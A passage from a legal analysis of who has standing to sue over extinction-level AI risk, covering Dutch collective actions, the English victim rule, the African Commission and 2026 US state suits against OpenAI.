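Dutch law allows a foundation or association to sue on behalf of people whose interests are similar enough to combine in one case. In 2021, a court in The Hague let environmental groups sue Shell on behalf of the residents of the Netherlands. It refused to let them represent the whole world's population, because the effects of climate change would vary too much from place to place. It also turned away more than 17,000 individuals who had joined the case, because the groups already represented their interests. Shell later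 won on appeal for other reasons.

Facing the same risk as everyone else therefore helps claimants in the Dutch courts, although it is a problem at the European Court of Human Rights. People who would all die in the same catastrophe have interests about as similar as interests can be. A Dutch foundation would still have to prove the danger and show that it represented the public well enough, but nobody could object that its supporters were no different from anyone else.

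English law has two rules on who can challenge a public body. In an ordinary judicial review, where a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully, the claimant needs only a "sufficient interest". Lord Reed explained in *Walton v Scottish Ministers* (2012), a Scottish case about a road, that a person may sometimes sue simply as a citizen. He wrote that the rule of law would fail if nobody could challenge an unlawful act because it affected everyone equally. But a claimant who relies on the Human Rights Act has a sufficient interest only if she is a victim. The climate group Plan B Earth and several individuals relied on the Act, but Mayer reports that the High Court refused to treat "a generalized future risk of harm to the global community" as enough to make somebody a victim.

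Someone in London bringing a claim about AI risk could therefore get into court fairly easily with an argument that didn't involve human rights, but she would have little to argue. No British statute requires ministers to regulate the most powerful AI models, and judges very rarely find a decision not to legislate unlawful. The duty she needs is in the Convention, and to rely on it she would have to satisfy the victim rule.

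Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission might avoid the problem. It can rely on the Human Rights Act in a judicial review without being a victim itself, as long as there is, or would be, at least one victim of the unlawful act. The words "would be" suit a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But a government could still argue that no one is a victim if everyone shares the danger, so the Commission would first have to win the argument about the comparative reading.

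The African human rights system is more open, because anyone can complain to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights about a breach of the African Charter, without being a victim or having a victim's permission. In 2001 the Commission decided a complaint by two organisations, one of them based in New York, about oil pollution in the Ogoni region of Nigeria. It found violations of several rights, including the right to life, and thanked the organisations for showing the usefulness of *actio popularis*, a complaint brought in the public interest. Complainants must still try the national courts first if those courts offer a real remedy. Governments often ignore the Commission's recommendations, and none of the leading AI developers is African, so the Commission has very little power to prevent extinction, even though it would hear a claim about it more readily than other human rights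 bodies would.

### When the claimant is a state

American states can sue for their residents without showing that any of them is more at risk than the rest. On 28 September 2026, James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order against OpenAI. In the motion, he accuses the company of "potentially civilization-ending endeavors", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. He also wants it to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop calling the product safe. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

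On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. West Virginia's complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, alleges that the public now faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and Montana's cites the company's own warnings about human extinction. The states want penalties and damages. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values. The allegations are unproven, and most of them concern harm to children and misleading claims about safety, so a judge could rule for the states on those points without mentioning extinction.

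All nine states rely partly on public nuisance, an old legal claim that helps to explain the comparative rule. A public nuisance interferes with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road. Traditionally, a private person could sue over one only if it had harmed her differently from the rest of the public, and the attorney general sued for everyone else. Turning away people with an ordinary share of the harm was reasonable because an official could act for them, but under a comparative rule without such an official, nobody can.

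An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but is also a politician who can drop the case or settle it for little money. An attorney general also can't help with a right-to-life claim, because the state is the defendant and its lawyers would be defending it.

Member states are the one kind of claimant that need not be a victim under the European Convention. Under Article 33, any member state can bring a case against another for breaching the Convention, and it can challenge the other state's laws before they harm a particular person. In January 2024, Ireland brought such a case over a British law on killings during the Northern Ireland conflict. Ireland could in principle bring another, arguing that Britain fails to protect people in Northern Ireland from AI developed in London.

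So even if the Court adopted the comparative reading, a government could still bring a case about extinction-level risk. But governments rarely sue another country over danger to that country's own residents, and any government that did so over AI would expect questions about its own laws.
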